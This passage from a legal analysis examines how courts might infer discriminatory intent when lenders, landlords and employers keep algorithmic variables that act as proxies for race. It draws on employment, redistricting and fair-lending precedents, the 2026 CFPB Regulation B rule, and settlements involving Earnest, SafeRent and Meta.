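*Penick* gives some support for treating an organization as a continuous decision-maker. The judges counted warnings that had reached the school board or its predecessors since 1954, even though the members had changed. By that reasoning, a warning to a bank executive would still count against the bank after the executive left. But the school board had a continuing duty to act on what it learned, and it is harder to argue that a bank still has the purpose of someone who has left. An applicant may prefer to sue the vendor as well, as Derek Mobley did over hiring software in *Mobley v. Workday*.

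### What the bank's records can prove

The clearest case is *masking*, in which someone wants to exclude a group and uses a model to hide that aim. An applicant would search old feature lists, code history, and emails for a version that used race openly, a search for variables that predict race, or several trial models with the racial make-up of the approved borrowers noted beside each. None of this is conclusive on its own, because a conscientious tester would also compare models by race. The masker would differ in choosing the variables *for* their racial effect, as North Carolina's legislature did with voting practices. If an applicant can prove that, the bank has acted "because of" race in the full sense of *Feeney*, and the closeness of the proxy matters little.

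At the other extreme, the bank trains a model in good faith and discovers the proxy only after it has started using it. The dates of the audit report, the model version log and the refusal notice then become important. If the bank refused an applicant in March and first learned in June what the school reveals, the June report is not evidence of why the bank chose the variable or refused that applicant. The only promising claim would be disparate impact, where the law allows one. A refusal in September is different, because by then someone at the bank had either decided to keep the model or failed to make a decision about it.

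Once the bank has had a clear warning and time to respond, keeping the variable starts to look like a choice. The warning might be an audit, a letter from a regulator, a complaint from a rejected applicant or an analyst's memo. The bank's replies matter more than the warning. A memo giving a reason related to repayment helps the bank, a reply showing that nobody read the audit suggests carelessness, and an email in which an employee welcomes the effect on Black applicants comes close to an admission of intent.

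When a lender keeps a proxy after being warned about it, how much a court can infer about the lender's purpose depends on how often innocent lenders do the same. Imagine 100 lenders with the same proxy in their models, five of which want fewer Black borrowers. All 100 receive the same audit, and those five keep the variable. If 20 of the other 95 also keep it, because they are slow or doubt the audit, only five of the 25 that kept it (20 percent) had a discriminatory purpose. If only three of the others keep it, the figure is five out of eight, or 63 percent, which would satisfy the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. No court will have such numbers, but the example shows why the strength of the inference varies from case to case. An innocent lender is more likely to ignore a vague complaint about a useful variable than a detailed audit of one it could drop without loss.

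The last possibility is that the bank avoids finding out. The evidence might be a canceled test, a refused budget request, an instruction not to compare results by race, or a contract that stops the vendor from supplying the comparison. In Columbus, the board refused to create an advisory group on the racial effects of school sites and refused to ask state officials for desegregation plans, and the trial judge counted both refusals against it. But the board already knew that its schools were segregated, while a bank that has never tested its model may not know the model's racial effects. The bank may also have respectable reasons for not testing. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race, so a test has to rely on estimates from names and addresses. Black and colleagues found that many lenders also deliberately keep data on race from their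 modelers.

If the bank strongly suspected that the variable was a near-perfect proxy for race and deliberately avoided confirming it, a court might treat the bank as if it had known, as American courts already do with willful blindness in parts of criminal law. The bank would then be in the same position as one that had read the audit, and the applicant would still have to show that the bank kept the variable because of race.

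### Audits as evidence against the people who run them

Testing a model may produce a record showing that the bank knew about the proxy, while a bank that never tests can plead ignorance. If knowingly using a close proxy were automatically intentional discrimination, as Fagan's short conclusion implies, a careless bank would be safest learning as little as possible about its model. The strict liability he proposes elsewhere would avoid this problem, because ignorance would be no defense.

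Under *Feeney*, an audit is less dangerous to the bank than it looks, because it proves at most that the bank knew about the proxy. If the bank reads the audit and drops the variable, or records a specific reason for keeping it, these records may help its defense. The minutes in *Arlington Heights* helped the village because they showed officials discussing zoning. A bank with no records would have to reconstruct its reasons years later, for a judge who has seen the disparity but no explanation for it. The bank most at risk is one that commissions an audit for show and then ignores it.

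Some companies have their lawyers commission the audit, since confidential communications made to get legal advice are usually privileged. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an employee could still have to testify about whether they knew that the school correlates with race. A bank that wants to rely on a favorable audit in court may also have to disclose the unfavorable parts.

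A lender that could lose a disparate impact case has a reason to test its model even if it doesn't care about fairness, because testing lets it fix the model before anyone sues. Federal agencies have weakened that reason by withdrawing disparate impact rules, although disparate impact liability survives under Title VII and under state and local laws (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). In a state with no such law, a car lender now gains little legal protection from testing, while an applicant who alleges intentional discrimination can still ask for the results.

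## The weaker proxy that was not used, as evidence

An audit can prove that a bank knew what its high school variable revealed, but not why the bank kept it. To help show why, an applicant may point to another model the bank could have used. The U.S. Supreme Court linked unused alternatives to intent in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), where Black workers challenged two general ability tests that a North Carolina paper mill required for its better jobs. The Court wrote that even if an employer proves its tests are job-related, workers can still show that another test would serve the employer's interest without a similar racial effect. It said this would be evidence that the employer was using its tests as a pretext for discrimination.

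This is much like Fagan's elimination argument, with tests in place of variables. But the Court did not have to apply it, because the mill had not justified its tests. The mill's study of whether they predicted performance was badly flawed.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) made the comparison harder for workers. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate, relying on its managers' judgment instead of formal criteria. The Court held that workers can bring disparate impact claims against such subjective decisions. Four justices added that an alternative's cost and other burdens are relevant to whether it would be as effective as the employer's practice. By that standard, a model that predicts repayment just as well but needs data a lender would have to buy may not be an equal alternative.

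A year later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a majority of the Court said that an employer who refuses an equally effective alternative undermines its claim that its reasons are nondiscriminatory. The refusal is the evidence of intent, and an employer can refuse only an alternative it knows about. Congress rewrote this part of Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer is now liable for disparate impact if a worker demonstrates a suitable alternative and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. Congress tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*.

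A worker who relies on this provision doesn't have to prove pretext. Proving intent is still worthwhile because the 1991 Act allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. A court can also use the employer's refusal as evidence of intent, though the employer can answer that Congress classified refusal as a kind of disparate impact. The law on disparate impact claims may change, since Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in the fall of 2026 that a disparate impact case headed to the Supreme Court could affect employment law.

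### Proving pretext

Workers who lack direct evidence of intent usually follow the steps in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic whom the aircraft maker had laid off, joined a protest that blocked the roads to its St. Louis plant. When he later applied for an advertised mechanic's job, the company turned him down and cited the protest. The Court set out three steps:

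1. The worker shows that he belongs to a protected group, applied for a job he was qualified for and did not get it, and that the employer went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer offers evidence of a lawful reason. It does not have to prove that this was the real reason.
3. The worker shows that the reason is a pretext. Green could do so by showing that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparable.

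A jury that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to. The unused alternative would come in at the third step, where it would be limited evidence. It shows only that the bank's stated reason for using the high school does not explain why the bank preferred it to another variable, not that the reason is untrue.

*Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978) shows this weakness. A superintendent relining blast furnaces hired only bricklayers he knew or others had recommended, and did not consider Black bricklayers who applied at the gate. The court of appeals thought he should have taken written applications and compared them. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employer accused of intentional discrimination needs a lawful reason for its decision but does not have to use the method that would consider the most minority applicants. After *Furnco*, a court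 can treat the bank's failure to use the weaker proxy as evidence of its purpose, but the bank does not discriminate intentionally merely by failing to use the best available model.

Several petitions in 2026 asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the *McDonnell Douglas* framework. The Court rejected a former medical school dean's petition in January (Gurrieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*) and another in the spring. Two more were due for consideration on September 28, according to Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test*. In October the Court refused to hear a career counselor's case that raised the issue again (Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). The framework remains in force, but the Court did not endorse it by refusing these cases.

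Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2 The McDonnell Douglas Doctrine* explains that one of the September petitions, *Shelton v. Cuyahoga Metropolitan Housing Authority*, also raised the question of whether a worker must disprove the employer's reason at the third step. This matters for proxies because the employer's reason may be true but incomplete. Title VII also forbids an employer to let race be a "motivating factor" alongside lawful ones. A worker who relies on that provision could accept that a variable predicts performance and still argue that race explains why the employer chose it over an equally good one.

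### Alternative maps

The most developed case law on unused alternatives concerns election districts. Federal courts do not stop a legislature from drawing districts to help a party, but the Constitution almost never lets it sort voters by race. In much of the South, most Black voters support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans, so either motive could explain the same boundary. A challenger can try to show that race was the motive by drawing another map that helps the party just as much with a smaller racial effect.

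*Cooper v. Harris* (2017) concerned North Carolina's 12th congressional district, where the state had raised the Black share of the voting-age population from 43.8 to 50.7 percent. The state said it was packing Democrats into the district. The challengers offered no alternative map, but the district's congressman testified that one of the mapmakers had spoken of having to raise the Black share above 50 percent, and an expert found that Black voters were three to four times as likely as white voters to end up in the district, regardless of party. The Supreme Court ruled for the challengers. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that an alternative map is useful evidence but "hardly the only means" of disproving a political explanation.

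The Court became much stricter in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), a case about a Charleston-area district that the legislature wanted to make safer for Republicans. Justice Alito reasoned that computers make alternative maps easy to produce, so a challenger with a strong case has every incentive to offer one. He concluded that the trial court should have drawn an adverse inference from the challengers' failure to offer such a map, which means assuming that they could not produce a suitable one. In a 2025 case about Texas, the Court called this inference "dispositive or near-dispositive".

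In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the demand to Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voting rules that give a racial group less opportunity to elect its preferred candidates. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but only one of its six districts had a Black majority. After a federal judge found that the Act probably required a second, the state drew one, and other voters challenged it as a racial gerrymander. The Court agreed with them 6–3, and Justice Alito wrote that a state violates Section 2 only if the evidence supports "a strong inference" that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

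Challengers must now draw their maps without using race as a criterion, and those maps must achieve all of the state's lawful goals, including its political ones, just as well as the state's own map does. The maps from the earlier Louisiana suit failed to meet the state's political goals because they put Julia Letlow, a Republican congresswoman whom the state wanted to protect, in a district with over twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans. Challengers also have to show that racial differences in voting are not simply differences between the parties.

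Alito also described a case that challengers could win. In his example, a state's own computer program produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason. He thought this would support a strong inference of racial motivation, and a court would not have to decide what the legislature was thinking. This closely resembles Fagan's argument, because the state already had acceptable alternatives and no lawful goal explains why it rejected them.

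Kagan objected in dissent that the new conditions are almost impossible to meet. She imagined a state with a circular district that is 90 percent Black, surrounded by five that are 90 percent white. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices, attaches each to a mostly white district, and announces that it wants six safe Republican seats. If Black residents vote heavily for Democrats, no map with a majority-Black district can deliver six Republican seats, so a challenge fails at the outset. Even if all the voters supported one party, the state could say that it wanted to protect an incumbent or preserve the core of an old district, and Kagan wrote that "the possibilities are endless." Two weeks later, the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) reported that some states were considering or had already enacted maps that eliminate majority-minority districts.

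These decisions do not bind a court in a credit or employment case. *Callais* interprets a voting statute in light of the Fifteenth Amendment. *Cooper* and *Alexander* apply a rule specific to districting that requires race to be the predominant consideration, while in most constitutional cases it is enough that race played some part. The Court also gives legislatures room to pursue partisan advantage, and credit law has no similarly protected motive.

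A judge might still borrow the adverse inference, reasoning that an applicant who has a computer but offers no better model probably has no case. That would often be unfair, because the census figures and election returns used to draw districts are public, while a bank's repayment records are private. An applicant may have no alternative model because the bank has not released the data needed to build one.

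Kagan's objection also applies to models. A bank could define its goal so narrowly that only its own model meets it, for example by adding requirements for simplicity or stability after the lawsuit begins. Fagan suggests letting the claimant propose a likely goal, such as maximizing profit. If the judge finds the proposal reasonable, the defendant would have to state its actual goals and their relative importance. This would help more if the defendant also had to produce pre-dispute records of those goals.

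### Why equally accurate models select different people

As in the earlier example of ten people competing for five places, equally accurate models can misjudge different people. Two models that each misjudge 100 of 1,000 borrowers may disagree about as many as 200 of them. This can happen because their developers used different samples or variables, or because training began from different random settings. Many inputs also contain overlapping information, so one model may learn from a borrower's high school what another learns from income and debts.

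To search for a less discriminatory model, a developer can train many versions and measure each one's accuracy and the gap between groups' approval rates, using data that played no part in training. Another method is to change what the training process minimizes:

prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates.

If λ is zero, the process optimizes only for accuracy. Raising λ allows more error in return for a smaller gap, so the developer can train a series of models at different values and choose among them. This method usually requires data on race during training, even if the finished model does not use race. Whether that is lawful is a separate question.

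Simple retraining brings diminishing returns. Suppose the gaps among equally accurate models follow a bell curve with an average of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 2. The smallest gap would average 6.9 points in a batch of ten models, 5.0 in a batch of 100 and 3.5 in a batch of 1,000. If the models vary only at random, the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap than all of the first *n* is 1 in *n* + 1. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* therefore treats the search as a problem of when to stop. Its procedure puts a probable upper limit on what further searching could achieve, and a firm could show the result to a court.

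Real searches often sacrifice some accuracy, as in Sharma's census test. Results can also look better than they are. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* argues that a fair comparison needs data that wasn't used to build either model. With hindsight, anyone can write a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid, but the rule may be useless for the next applicants. Even a fair test will overstate the winner's performance if someone uses it to pick the best of 1,000 models, so the winner needs a second test on fresh data.

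The large number of equally good models weakens the inference of intent in one respect. If half of them have a smaller racial gap than the bank's model, the bank could easily have chosen its model by chance. The choice would look more suspicious if 990 out of 1,000 had a smaller gap, because picking at random would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. Even then, the bank may have had an innocent reason to restrict its search that the 1,000 models do not reflect, such as a need to explain its decisions to customers.

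### Replacing X with a weaker proxy

Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers and knows which of them repaid. As in the earlier example, 300 of them belong to group B, and X identifies the group almost perfectly. The first model uses X. The second instead uses W, which is whether the borrower overdrew an account in the past year. 150 members of B did so, as did 150 of the other 700 borrowers. The correlation with group membership is 0.93 for X and only 0.29 for W. Each model would approve 800 of the borrowers.

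| | Model with X | Model with W |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in B | 180 of 300 (60 percent) | 216 of 300 (72 percent) |
| Approved outside B | 620 of 700 (89 percent) | 584 of 700 (83 percent) |
| Defaults, if equally accurate | 40 | 40 |
| Defaults, if W is slightly worse | 40 | 44 |

If both models have 40 defaults, the bank's interest in repayment gives it no reason to prefer X. Choosing X shifts 36 approvals from members of B to other people. If a committee saw this table and chose X without giving another reason, that would be fairly strong evidence that it wanted fewer borrowers from B. The bank could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the overdraft data were expensive or unreliable.

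If the bank never trained the second model, the same table shows that the bank could have avoided the harm, but not that it wanted the harm. If the applicant's lawyer presents the second model during the lawsuit and the bank refuses to switch, the bank is making a new decision, knowing about the alternative. That refusal is stronger evidence of the bank's purpose toward future applicants than of why it rejected this one.

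Now suppose the second model has 44 defaults. If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000, the model with X makes $520,000 and the model with W makes $492,000. The default rates differ by only half a percentage point, but the model with W makes 5.4 percent less profit. The bank now has a lawful reason to prefer X, and a court applying the *Callais* standard would reject the comparison because W does not serve the bank's goal as well.

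A more flexible approach could still allow some of the inference. The $28,000 would be a less convincing reason for choosing X if the bank had recently given up $50,000 to simplify its model, or if nobody had mentioned profit when the committee made the choice.

The loss may also be due to chance. Suppose the models disagree about 100 borrowers, with 50 approved only by the first model and 50 only by the second. Three of the first group default, and seven of the second. If both groups had a true default rate of 10 percent, a difference of four or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in four. With 100 times as many borrowers and the same proportions, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

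Even a real loss would not settle the matter if X predicted default only by identifying members of B, because the bank's $28,000 gain would then come from guessing who belongs to B.

### Who has to search

Fagan would leave it to claimants to find an alternative. He concedes that a firm can often test a model without a given variable at little cost, but a firm required to search also decides when to stop, and one that profits from discrimination may stop early or lie. He thinks a duty to search "reasonably" would not solve this problem, because courts would have to examine the model and a complicated record to decide whether the firm had done enough.

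Fagan proposes a competition instead. Someone sets aside test data that resemble the firm's applicants, or generates artificial data with the same features. Each side builds a model without seeing the test data, and the model that achieves the goal with the least proxy power wins. To cover the claimants' costs, he suggests class actions, contingency fees or a philanthropist who pays for a model that many claimants can adapt.

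The competition also works against human decision-makers who leave no record of their reasoning. In one of Fagan's examples, a committee considers 300 managers for promotion and rejects all 25 who are over 40. An algorithm that is expected to produce the same profit with a better balance of ages counts as a less discriminatory alternative, even though nobody can see how the committee decided.

But proxy power is a poor basis for comparing the two models, because Fagan's R-squared test gives closer proxies lower scores and so could favor the model with X. Comparing the models' approval gaps at the same number of defaults would be better. Fagan allows for this when he notes that competing algorithms can be judged by their outputs.

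Access to data is a harder problem. Fagan points to public datasets for training, but these may lack the variables a particular bank uses, and artificial data are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Even the bank's own records are incomplete, because they show repayment only for applicants it approved. If an older model rejected most people with X, neither side has much evidence about whether such people would repay.

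Fagan is partly answering *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by the legal scholar Pauline Kim and four co-authors. The paper argues that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. It concludes that a firm should have to show that it made a reasonable search before it can justify a model with unequal effects. The stopping procedure in *Statistical Guarantees* partly answers Fagan's worry about firms that stop searching too early, since it gives a court something more definite to check than good faith.

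For a claim of intentional discrimination, the duty has another advantage over the competition. A model that the claimant's expert builds during the lawsuit proves that an alternative exists, but not that the bank knew about it when it rejected the applicant. A required search would leave a dated record of the models the bank tried, their errors and their approval rates. If that record includes the model with W and the bank used the model with X anyway, the applicant can ask the people who chose it to explain why.

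## Proxy rules and algorithm lawsuits in credit, housing and hiring

Lawsuits over algorithms have not yet fully tested Fagan's argument. People who sue over credit models, housing ads or hiring software usually rely on disparate impact, because outsiders can rarely tell what anyone at the company knew or wanted. Federal agencies are now abandoning disparate impact where they can, which makes proof of intent more important. Several states are keeping it, and some have written rules that explicitly address proxies.

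### The 2026 credit rule

Regulation B is the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977 it stated that Congress intended an "effects test" (another name for disparate impact) to apply to lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces that statement with its opposite. The Bureau published the new rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. About 64,500 people and organizations had commented on the proposal, most of them opposed, and the Bureau adopted it without changes.

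The rule keeps one kind of liability for neutral criteria. Under its official commentary, a lender breaks the law if the criteria work as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on those characteristics. The words "advantaging or" mean that this includes criteria meant to help a minority group. The Attorney General's July 2025 memorandum to recipients of federal money also covers such criteria.

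The commentary doesn't require a proxy to be a close match. A lender is liable if it picks even a loose proxy in order to exclude Black borrowers, but not if its model just happens to contain a nearly perfect one. The commentary also doesn't mention alternatives. The word "applied" helps an applicant whose bank bought its model from a vendor, because the bank can be liable for how it uses a criterion that someone else designed.

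The bank's reason for using the variable determines whether knowing use is enough. Suppose a bank learns that its high school variable is a near-perfect proxy for race but keeps it because nobody wants to retrain the model. The bank knows about the harm but doesn't intend it, so its knowledge alone would not meet the wording. The applicant could still try to show that the bank's real reason was race by presenting an equally accurate model that omits the high school variable.

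A bank is in a weaker position if it keeps using applicants' school because the school predicts repayment only by revealing race. Such a bank acts on applicants' probable race, so it arguably disadvantages them "based on" race even if it bears them no ill will. In explaining the rule, the CFPB also described the practices that remain unlawful as those "intentionally designed or applied as proxies for prohibited characteristics". This is slightly broader than the commentary, because a bank that wants only profit can still intentionally use the school as a proxy for race.

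Another passage from the Bureau seems to support Fagan more directly, but it concerns damages and does not change the commentary's demand for an intention to help or harm. Under the Act, courts setting punitive damages must consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Critics argued that this would be pointless if every violation had to be intentional. The Bureau replied that the provision could refer to degrees of intentional conduct, such as "purposeful, knowing". An applicant could quote this reply against a bank that claims only malice counts. But the Bureau was discussing intentional failure to comply with the law, and a bank can know that a school correlates with race without thinking that using the school is illegal.

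The commentary on credit scoring favors lenders. It used to warn that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged under the effects test. The Bureau removed that warning but kept the statement that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". The commentary now mentions a risk of disparate treatment only when lenders combine a score with individual discretion. A bank with a school variable would surely cite this. The applicant could answer that "generally" allows exceptions, and that the scoring system's designers may have had a proxy in mind.

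### Testing under the new rule

Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they may still check their results using estimates of applicants' race, a method they call proxy analysis. The Bureau declined to answer because it thought the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. One industry commenter wanted the Bureau to say that statistical imbalances alone can never prove disparate treatment, but the Bureau declined and left that question to the courts.

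A cautious lender that tests its model may create evidence that it knew about a proxy. If it then changes the model to narrow a racial gap, someone may accuse it of acting on race, since the Bureau said that pressure to avoid unequal effects can lead lenders to do that. The Act protects some self-tests from disclosure, but Regulation B limits this protection to tests that produce information not available from the lender's files, such as reports by people posing as applicants. The protection does not cover a statistical check of existing loan records.

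Two companies that sell such checks, BLDS and SolasAI, are plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the rule, along with the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and another nonprofit. According to their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), both companies have lost work as lenders adjust to the change. The companies have a financial interest in making this claim. If the drop in demand is widespread, fewer lenders will find out what their variables reveal, and claims of knowing use will become harder to prove as borrowers come to depend on them.

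### The dispute over the statute

The Bureau based the rule mainly on the text of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. In its view, these words refer to a lender's reasons, unlike "otherwise make unavailable", the phrase in the Fair Housing Act on which *Inclusive Communities* relied. NFHA and the other plaintiffs answer that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" to describe barriers that were unlawful because of their effects, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. They also point out that bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the Act to intentional discrimination did not pass.

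The most difficult precedent for the CFPB is another part of *Inclusive Communities*, where the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on real estate loans also allows impact claims. That section forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and, like the credit statute, contains no phrase about results. The CFPB distinguishes the two laws by pointing to a nearby exemption in the housing act for appraisers who consider factors other than protected traits. That exemption would be unnecessary if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and the credit statute has nothing comparable. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on an exemption that Congress added years after the original ban.

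Lower-court decisions give limited support to either side. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed it does without deciding. The Supreme Court vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. None of the four courts analyzed the statute's text closely.

The plaintiffs also object that the public had only 32 days to comment, over Thanksgiving, and that Russell Vought had no lawful authority to act as the Bureau's director. They argue that lenders' models can "bake in" past discrimination, so removing impact liability will increase discrimination in a market that increasingly relies on automated decisions. The CFPB replied that policy cannot override the statute, and that impact liability might discourage AI models that would extend credit to more people.

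The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders have been subject to the new rule since July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., scheduled written arguments until January 12, 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the Bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit, in Massachusetts, on October 29, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), their lawyers' announcement, says they object to the same three parts of the rule: disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programs. Both suits challenge a regulation, and neither accuses a lender of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Neither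 court has ruled on the merits.

A borrower can still bring an impact claim under the credit statute and argue that the Bureau misread it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means, without having to defer to an agency. The rule also does not cover some car dealers, because the Federal Reserve Board kept its authority to write the credit rules for them.

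### A college's default rate as a lending variable

Massachusetts took a different approach in 2025, when it settled with Earnest, a student lender whose model used a variable much like Fagan's high school. According to the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often a college's borrowers default, until September 2017. The rate produced a subscore that raised or lowered an applicant's total score. The Attorney General alleged that the subscore penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, both in approvals and in loan terms.

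This was a disparate-impact theory, and no court ruled on it. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $2.5 million to avoid litigation. It also agreed to stop using the default rate and to give up a rule, which it had applied until June 2023, that automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card. The Attorney General alleged that this rule risked unequal outcomes by national origin.

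Fagan's argument would have had mixed prospects against Earnest. People at the company chose the model's variables and weights by hand, rather than leaving the choice to an automatic training process. But the settlement gives no figure for how closely a college's default rate tracks race, and colleges with very different student bodies can have the same rate. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, so the company is less likely to have known the variable's effect.

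Massachusetts treated the lack of testing as an unfair business practice in itself, though in a case about intent the same fact would help the lender. The state relied partly on the federal credit statute, which the CFPB now reads more narrowly, and partly on its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB's rule does not change.

Applicants would have had trouble discovering the variable. Federal law requires lenders to give people specific reasons for a rejection, and Earnest's employees chose those reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational variables that the models used. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that employees picked another reason when the right one was missing. A graduate who lost points for their college's default rate might therefore have received a letter giving a different reason. A false reason is often evidence of pretext,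 but here a badly designed menu could explain it.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its lending models every year and to keep an inventory of the models, the data behind them and the test results. Earnest must also keep records of each automated decision for four years. If a test shows that a variable is a close proxy for race, Earnest could hardly claim not to know. Its records would help a later applicant show when the company found out and what it did next.

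### Housing models without close proxies

Housing law still allows impact claims, but in August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to protect many models from them. A landlord or lender could have defeated a claim about a model in any of three ways:

1. By identifying the model's main inputs and showing that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected class, and that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid aim.
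2. By showing that a recognized outside company that sets industry standards had produced the model, and that the defendant had used it as intended.
3. By showing that a neutral expert had validated the model and found no close proxies among its inputs.

Fagan argues that a near-perfect proxy can make a decision-maker liable, while under the first and third defenses HUD would have treated the absence of close proxies as a reason to excuse one. But a model's inputs can reveal race even if none of them is a close proxy, as in the earlier example of 25 facts that are weak proxies separately and a strong one together. A lender could have used the defense by showing a court each of the 25 inputs separately. HUD also did not define "close", so a court would have had to choose a threshold.

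Civil rights groups and computer scientists raised the problem of combined inputs. They also objected to the second defense, which would have let a landlord avoid liability by blaming a vendor. A rejected tenant would then have had to sue a company they had never dealt with, and the landlord would have had little reason to ask how the model worked.

HUD's final rule of September 2020 replaced all three defenses with a more general one for practices meant to predict a valid outcome. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked that rule just before it was due to take effect. In 2023 HUD went back to its 2013 rule, which has no special defense for algorithms. In January 2026 it proposed to delete that rule and leave the standard for disparate-impact claims to the courts. Deleting the rule would not abolish these claims, because the Supreme Court based them on the statute in *Inclusive Communities*,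 but it would remove HUD's written account of who has to prove what, including who must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* shows how such a claim can proceed without proof of intent. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, lost an apartment in Massachusetts after SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score. She and others alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored that vouchers pay much of the rent, which disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic voucher holders. In 2023 a federal judge allowed their disparate-impact claims to proceed, and the following year SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. A claim that SafeRent had used credit history *because of* race would have needed evidence about the people who designed the score.

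### Advertising audiences built without protected traits

Facebook used to let housing advertisers upload a list of customers and ask for a "Lookalike Audience" of similar users. To settle civil rights lawsuits in 2019, the company created Special Ad Audiences, a version for housing, job and credit ads that excluded sex, age and some other traits from its inputs. The original remained available for other ads, so researchers could compare the two.

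Piotr Sapiezynski, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues compared Facebook's ordinary Lookalike Audiences with audiences built without sex and age in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). They assembled lists whose make-up they controlled, for instance by varying the share of women, had Facebook build both kinds of audience from each list, and measured who was in them. The audiences built without sex and age leaned toward the sex and age of the original list nearly as strongly as the Lookalike Audiences did. The researchers also found racial skew. The information that remained about Facebook's users was enough to reproduce much of the effect of the removed traits.

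The experiment is good evidence that deleting a trait can fail in a large commercial system. The researchers could not identify a near-perfect proxy, because they could see only the lists they supplied and the audiences they got back. The results are also weak evidence of purpose, since a tool that looks for people similar to a list of women will tend to find women unless someone designs it not to. But Facebook kept offering Special Ad Audiences for more than two years after the researchers first released their results in 2019, so the company could not easily have claimed later that nobody had warned it.

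In *United States v. Meta Platforms* (2022), the Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company under the Fair Housing Act over the two audience tools and the system that decides which users see an ad. It alleged that Meta had committed disparate treatment by classifying users by protected traits and designing algorithms that relied on those traits, and that Meta's system also had an unjustified disparate impact. The parties announced a settlement the same day. A judge approved it without ruling on either theory, and Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Even a ruling on the treatment claim might not have settled Fagan's question, because the government alleged that Meta used protected traits themselves, not just close proxies.

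Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, and agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences. It also agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing ad with the larger group eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow any difference between the two groups. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

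The new system shows that Meta could deliver housing ads with smaller disparities. But Meta built it after the government sued, so it is weak evidence of why the company had not done so before. An internal proposal for such a system from 2020, with a note explaining why managers rejected it, would be much better evidence of purpose. The remedy also depends on Meta estimating users' race, which it could not do if the law required it to know nothing about their race.

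In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, filed in a District of Columbia court in February 2025, a civil rights group alleges that Meta's ad delivery system disproportionately steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public universities to white users. District law covers practices with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination, so the group does not have to prove that Meta intended to discriminate. No court has yet decided whether the system discriminates. If the group does try to prove intent, it can cite years of published research on how Meta delivers ads. Meta can respond that it shows people the ads they are most likely to click.

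### Hiring software and Derek Mobley's lawsuit

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Many employers use Workday to screen applicants, and Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without getting one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

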